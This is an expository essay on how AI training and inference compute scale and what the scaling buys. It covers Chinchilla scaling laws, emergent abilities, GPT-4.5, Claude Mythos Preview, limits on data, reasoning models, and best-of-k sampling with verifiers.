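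Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. The length of a leading training run has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but there is a point at which a longer run stops making sense. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and can choose to start training T years before it. An earlier start allows more training but means using older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the result is proportional to:

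T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes yearly gains of 1.35-fold from chips and 3-fold from methods, so r is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Faster progress shortens the best run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months. On current trends, runs will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though the 90% range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

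Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
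| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, since they want to see how much money one generation earns before they fund the next. Longer lead times delay that evidence. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implies. The estimate used OpenAI as its example, starting from growth of 2.2-fold a year in the company's stock of compute. OpenAI later planned to triple its spending in 2026, so the slowdown had not yet reached it.

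People have predicted a slowdown too early before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued early in the 2020s that AI developers would have to move away from relying on ever more compute, but developers kept increasing it fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030 and projected training runs 1,000 times as large as those of 2025. Training runs had room to grow partly because a leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity.

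Compute will probably grow much more slowly after 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Without one, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. That date is consistent with growth from better chips alone, since another 10,000-fold increase at 49% a year would take 23 years.

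### What slower growth would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay progress in AI agents. It measures progress by the "time horizon" developed by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of software task, measured by how long people take to do it, that an agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

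In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also need compute. If the compute for experiments grows more slowly, methods eventually improve more slowly too:

growth rate of methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, the researchers conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

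Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model implies that agents that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

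OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The model therefore implies that if budgets were flat and cheaper chips alone increased compute by 49% a year, the time horizon would double about every 21 months instead of every seven.

The evidence for this proportionality is only modest. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

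A bigger concern is the forecast's assumption that only compute holds back research. If AI systems can do much of the researchers' work, methods might improve quickly even when compute grows slowly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. But these agents also need compute, and better training ideas still have to be tested on chips. The forecast could therefore be too pessimistic even if it is right that compute is important.

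### Lower prices or more investment?

Higher spending explains more of the growth in training runs than cheaper compute does. Even if a dollar bought no more compute than it did in 2020, the growth in spending would have given developers about 1,300 times as much. With flat budgets, cheaper compute would have given them about eight times as much, which is less than the actual increase over a year and a half.

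Falling prices also indirectly cause some of the growth in spending. At 2020 prices, today's largest training runs would cost about eight times as much, and investors might have refused to pay for them. Cheaper answers also attract customers, whose payments help fund the next run. These trends don't show how large this indirect effect is.

Falling costs explain more of the growth in how much developers can do with finished models than of the growth in training compute. The cost of an answer of a given standard has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. If a company also spends four times as much on answers each year, it can produce 20 to 52 times as many as the year before. Lower costs account for 54% to 65% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, and most of the savings come from better methods rather than cheaper chips. It is therefore more plausible that falling costs lead to new capabilities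 through running many models, or running one for longer, than through training a larger one. If training budgets levelled off, falling costs would account for more of the growth in training compute, but that growth would be much slower than it has been since 2020.

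## What does a larger training run buy?

At its recent pace, training compute grows roughly a hundredfold every three years. An increase of that size removes half or slightly more of the part of a model's loss that training can remove. Researchers can predict this drop fairly precisely, but they are much less able to predict what the model will then do well.

### Bigger models or more text?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a power law, which means that each doubling in size multiplied it by the same factor. For models with plenty of text to learn from, they found:

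L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling a model's number of parameters multiplied its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion. Loss fell in the same way with more text and with more compute, as long as nothing else limited the model, and a tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

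Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the budget, they would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers took a similar approach with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

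In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. A model of intermediate size had the lowest loss at each budget, because very small models had too little capacity and very large ones used up the budget before training on enough text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

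To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run. The gain came from a better method, not more compute, although finding that method took hundreds of training runs.

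The two teams disagreed mainly because of details that matter most in small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older result, then changed how they counted the last layer's compute, how long they warmed up training, and how they tuned it at each model size. With those changes, they got Chinchilla's rule.

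Small experiments can miss a scaling law if they try too few combinations of training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations for each model size. With 256, they could fit an accurate one using models of just 4 to 34 million parameters. The choice of settings matters less for larger models. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

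### Ten times the model and ten times the text

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a single formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from the limited amount of training text. The team fitted the constants A, B, α and β to its experiments. Only the last two terms can shrink, and their sum is the reducible loss. Training compute is about 6ND, as in the calculation for GPT-3.

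Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten raises the compute a hundredfold, to 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the published fit, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, so the size term shrinks to 10^−0.34, or 46%, of its old value, and the text term to 10^−0.28, or 52%.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the errors worse. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the original paper's advice, while the corrected constants give about 20.

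| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that no model can remove (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla: loss due to size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: loss due to limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla: reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss with 100 times the compute | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Share of reducible loss that remains | 50% | 44% |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.94 → 1.81 | 1.97 → 1.89 |

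The constants are still uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the same experiments and got 1.91 for E, or 1.89 with a slightly different measure of error. With the first fit, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves about 41% of the reducible loss. So a hundred times the compute roughly halves the reducible loss whichever constants are right, but estimates of how much loss can still be removed differ by a factor of two.

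The total loss falls by only 4% to 6%. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the typical probability rises from about 14% to 15% or 16%. The next halving would take another hundredfold increase in compute, to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Whether that is worth paying for depends on what the small remaining improvements contain. Branwen argued that they contain most of the reasoning and knowledge.

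Applying the formula to current models also requires extrapolating far beyond the data behind it. Most of the experiments used less than 10²² FLOP, while Grok 3 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their data, which would make the formula's predictions less accurate the further it is extrapolated.

### Why smooth loss can produce sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, described tasks on which small models did no better than guessing but larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

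The way a test awards marks can create such a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Its accuracy per token rises steadily, but its score stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023, reporting that the jumps "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025).

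The way tests are marked does not explain every sudden jump in scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on MMLU with the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Scores still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, after which they rose. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small model many times from different random starting points and tested it on adding numbers longer than those it was trained on. The results fell into two clusters, good and bad, even with a continuous score. If that happens in large models too, some sudden abilities depend partly on luck, and a developer that can afford only one large run cannot know in advance whether it will get a good result or a bad one.

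*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes an analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, which found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Both collections mix many model families and training recipes, so the average would look gradual even if each family improved suddenly at a different size.

Researchers also disagree about how well test scores can be predicted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes to the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose smoothly for one team's models but went up and down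 for another's.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that a simple formula fitted twelve popular benchmarks:

−ln(Q) = A ÷ C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α differ from test to test. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. When the team fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times as large, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

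These two results can be reconciled. Krajewski and colleagues kept the network design, the training text and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They also left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing, because those results were noisy. Excluding those runs makes sense for predicting how fast a known ability will improve, but it removes the models in which a new ability has not yet appeared. A developer can use their formula to predict how much better a model will get at something it can already do a little, but not to predict abilities that no smaller model shows.

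A model's loss predicts its abilities better than its size or training compute alone. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same text that reach the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. Loss is much less useful for comparing models trained on different text.

### What score can a given budget reach?

A developer deciding how much to spend wants to know the best score it can reasonably expect after all the later stages of training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones, nearly all for models that anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, rather than the highest score, because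 a few results in any such collection are outliers.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute of GPT-3, they estimated these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
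| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To check how long such estimates stay accurate, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. If a curve still holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four of the six tests, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%, so newer methods had hardly raised the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the earlier curve.

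The pattern is similar for model size. In the researchers' fit, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, so further training could add little. Pretraining seems to supply most of a model's knowledge, while later training makes a much bigger difference to mathematics. Some of the small models' progress probably also came from extra compute, since developers have been training them on more and more text.

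These findings have three weaknesses. The curves based on compute had an average error of 2.2 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 from guessing the same limit for every model. The study also compares models that companies chose to publish, and a company with ten times the compute usually has better researchers and data too, so compute may not explain all of the difference. And 10²⁴ FLOP is about a five-hundredth of what Grok 3 used, so the estimates are weak evidence about the largest models.

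### GPT-4.5 and the talk of a wall

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimated that the model took about ten times the compute of GPT-4, with perhaps five times the parameters and twice the training text, though OpenAI published no figures. The model was a test of pretraining because OpenAI hadn't trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

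| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns". The model cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Interconnects saw no clear jump in the abilities that benchmarks measure. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in many areas, and suggested that this was partly because GPT-4.5's training data was older. Epoch AI analyst Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weak coding as "a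 big disaster".

But GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, by a wide margin on three. It looked poor mainly beside reasoning models, which had improved at mathematics and code by a much cheaper method. On factual questions it scored far higher than o3-mini, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that knowledge depends most on the size of the pretraining run.

GPT-4.5 was also a fairly small step up in compute. It used perhaps ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier whole-number GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase removes only about 30% to 34% of the reducible loss. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o may understate the benefit of more compute, because OpenAI had a year after GPT-4 to improve its methods before it released GPT-4o. The comparison could also overstate the benefit, since OpenAI said that changes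 to GPT-4.5's architecture and training process had improved it too.

OpenAI then released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), training models to reason let developers reach a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training could produce roughly the same result as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training methods. A company short of time and chips would therefore put off its next very large run, even if larger runs still improved models as much as before.

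Chips were scarce. You's estimate was that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, many of them already used to serve customers or run experiments. He did not expect a run that large before 2027. Epoch AI thought reasoning training would keep producing gains for little compute for not much more than another year, after which companies would return to larger runs. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

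Some evidence from that period counts against scale. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI noted that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies. A developer can lose the advantage of a larger run if its methods are behind those of its competitors.

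Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, and credited both better pretraining and better later training. This is good evidence that pretraining was still producing gains. It is weaker evidence that scale was responsible, because Google did not publish the model's size or compute, and "better pretraining" could equally mean better text or better methods.

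### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest case for a return to scale came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's published results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's earlier models had improved along a nearly straight line, at about 15.5 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken six months.

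Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends heavily on where the faster trend begins. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts with Opus 4.6. With so few models after the break, one unusually good result can produce either number. Anthropic also included internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and put Mythos about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better Mythos is in practice at discovering them.

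It is uncertain whether scale caused the jump. Neither Mythos Preview's parameter count nor its training compute is public. According to leaked information, it is the first of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that training took about 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, the training run was about as large as the industry's long-run trend would predict for 2026, although it may have been a large step for Anthropic.

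Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, and said the work was too sensitive to describe in detail. It said this to rule out the idea that AI had sped up the research, so a larger training run could still have contributed. But the statement suggests that new methods contributed too.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. We would expect this if size was an important cause of the jump, since Opus 4.7 belongs to the smaller tier. It would be harder to explain if the jump came entirely from a new method that also works on smaller models. But Anthropic may not have had time to use its latest methods in Opus 4.7, and a single pair of models isn't enough to establish the cause.

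Anthropic went on to sell models of the larger class, releasing Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). In November, Artificial Analysis ranked the later Fable 5.2 first among the models it had tested. The larger models have therefore led more than once, and customers were willing to pay for them. But each release has also brought new methods, and without published figures for compute, outsiders can't tell how much of the lead is due to size.

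### Why developers trained small models for longer

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards. That is partly why developers spent much of 2023 and 2024 making models smaller and training them on more text.

By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, or about 104 for each parameter. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion. Training the smaller model would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But it would use 70 billion fewer FLOP for each token it later produced, so the developer would make up the difference after about 2.5 trillion tokens. That is 2.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, which a popular chatbot produces quickly.

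Shrinking the model again takes much more compute. At 17.5 billion parameters, the developer would need about 29 trillion tokens and more than five times Chinchilla's training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss due to size alone would exceed the target. Distillation and better data can lower these limits, as the cheap models of 2026 show, but a developer can't keep shrinking models forever with extra training. Erdil also pointed out that the switch to Chinchilla's rule was a one-time change, so the shrinking it caused wouldn't continue.

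### How much text is left?

Training small models for longer uses up text faster, and the supply of text is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 292 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text written by people, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate already allows for poor-quality text and for using good text more than once.

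At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute needed to use D tokens is:

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3D²

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then use about 58 trillion tokens. The stock of 300 trillion would be enough for 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 27 times as much compute, which training runs would reach in about two years at the recent pace of growth. The uncertainty in the stock alone means the limit could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If developers preferred smaller models and used 100 tokens per parameter, they would run out of text at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Higher-quality text may help, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that it lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

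If developers ran out of new text, they could still make progress by training larger models, but the loss due to limited text would remain. In the corrected fit, limited text accounts for nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would therefore remove only a little more than half of the reducible loss, whereas ten times the parameters and ten times the text would remove 56%.

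Developers can also train on the same text several times. Chinchilla's training run made 3.4 passes over its copy of Wikipedia and less than one over most of its other sources. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes soon became much less useful.

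Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, can let training compute keep growing without more human text. A developer can use a lot of compute on each training token, for example by having a large model write many solutions to a problem and keeping the best. Erdil compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games it played against itself. Cheaper compute also makes synthetic data cheaper to produce. OpenAI used data from smaller models to train GPT-4.5. Synthetic data also makes it harder to say how much compute a model took, because the total might have to include the model that wrote the data, as Epoch AI points out.

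Synthetic data works best where its accuracy can be checked. A program can test whether code runs or whether a mathematical answer is right, so a developer can discard the mistakes before training on the rest. New facts are much harder to produce this way, because a model can't reliably generate facts it hasn't learned. Larger pretraining runs have also improved factual knowledge most consistently, so a shortage of human text would probably limit gains in factual knowledge first.

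## What does more computing per question buy from a single model?

A developer can also use more compute each time a trained model answers, without changing the model. The model can write a longer chain of thought before answering, or attempt the same question many times from scratch. Either way, the compute grows with the number of tokens. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that uses 35 billion of its parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. An answer of 128,000 tokens, the most the company allowed in training, takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention.

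### A longer chain of thought

A transformer does roughly the same arithmetic for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. To do more work on a hard question, it has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. Pretraining alone doesn't teach a model to do this well over thousands of tokens, so developers use reinforcement learning to teach it.

Microsoft AI started from a model that had never seen examples of such reasoning. It trained the model much as DeepSeek had trained R1, favouring answers that scored above their group's average. A program or another model gave the scores, and each answer's "advantage" measured how far it stood out:

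advantage = (its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This scoring helps explain why DeepSeek's model began to check its work without being told to: if answers that include a check are right more often, training makes checking more common. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because all the answers score the same, so the company filtered out problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

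Microsoft AI first capped answers at 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the cap until it reached 128,000. It also deducted points for length, in proportion to how often the model solved the problem. An answer to a problem the model solved 90% of the time lost nine times as many points as an equally long answer to one it solved 10% of the time. This encouraged short answers to easy questions while still allowing long answers to hard ones.

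OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It reported that scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual pattern as a formula, in which f is a rising curve and α and β set how much each kind of compute counts:

accuracy ≈ f(α × log training compute + β × log inference compute)

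In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about as many points as the one before. Toby Ord estimated the size of this effect from OpenAI's charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (University of Oxford, November 2025). A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase and 9 for each doubling. He found similar slopes for Anthropic's first reasoning model and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles, though scores level off sooner for some other combinations of model and test.

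The logarithm probably comes from how question difficulty varies. If as many questions need 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as need 10,000 to 100,000, each of those tenfold increases in length lets the model answer the same number of additional questions.

### Many separate attempts

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, its chance of at least one right answer in k independent attempts is:

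1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, it needs about ten times as many attempts to do as well. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right. Someone still has to identify the right answer, and at a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts produce on average 99 wrong answers and one right one. If a verifier occasionally passes a wrong answer, its errors soon limit the accuracy of the final choice. The table assumes a 1% chance per attempt, a verifier that never rejects a right answer, and a user who picks at random among the answers that pass.

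| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier passes 1 in 1,000 wrong answers | Verifier passes 1 in 100 wrong answers | No verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 1% |

A verifier that accepts one bad answer in 100 caps success at about 50%, because bad answers are so much more common than good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that extra inference compute helps only when the attempts are varied enough and the selection among them is good enough. Software tests and formal proof checkers can make that selection well enough, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a short story. Taking the most common answer needs no verifier, but it fails when the right answer is rare.

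The formula also applies to individual questions, not to a benchmark's average. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a reasoning task called BoxNet. The model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. If every problem had the same 3.8% chance of being solved, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts each, but it solved only 34%. Its chance on most of the problems must have been close to zero.

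### More reliable, or able to do more?

Reinforcement learning can raise the chance of success on each attempt without widening the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared them with the originals. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each.

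The training seems to narrow the model's choice of strategy. On 240 questions, the original Qwen model averaged 3.24 different approaches per question, and the trained one averaged 2.66. On one programming problem, the original tried three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. This is efficient if binary search works, but otherwise every attempt fails.

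Training can also increase the share of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. On BoxNet, training raised the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9%. This doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy, because making an existing strategy more common can have the same effect. If training raises a working strategy's frequency from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%.

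*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines more precisely what reinforcement learning changes, using chess because a program can check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. In larger models, it hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts.

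For most users, the difference between reliability and new ability matters less than it may seem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem needs 69 attempts and a perfect verifier to reach a 50% chance. If the developer uses a verifier during training to raise the model's chance to 50% per attempt, the user gets the same success rate from one attempt without a verifier.

### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

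Ord argues that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet it was probably developed from. At the same number of tokens, the earlier model scored only slightly worse. But the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its lead came from those extra tokens.

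Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* studied the same pair and attributed the improvement about equally to training and longer thinking. It measured the effect of training by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. Even then, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the improvement attributed to training came from longer answers. This favours Ord's reading, at least for these two models.

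Ord estimates that reinforcement learning also yields little improvement for the compute it uses. In OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on the AIME from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart, covering o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, ten times the reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times the tokens per answer.

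Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute while it was a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord thought that scaling reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times might bring one or two more jumps before it became too expensive.

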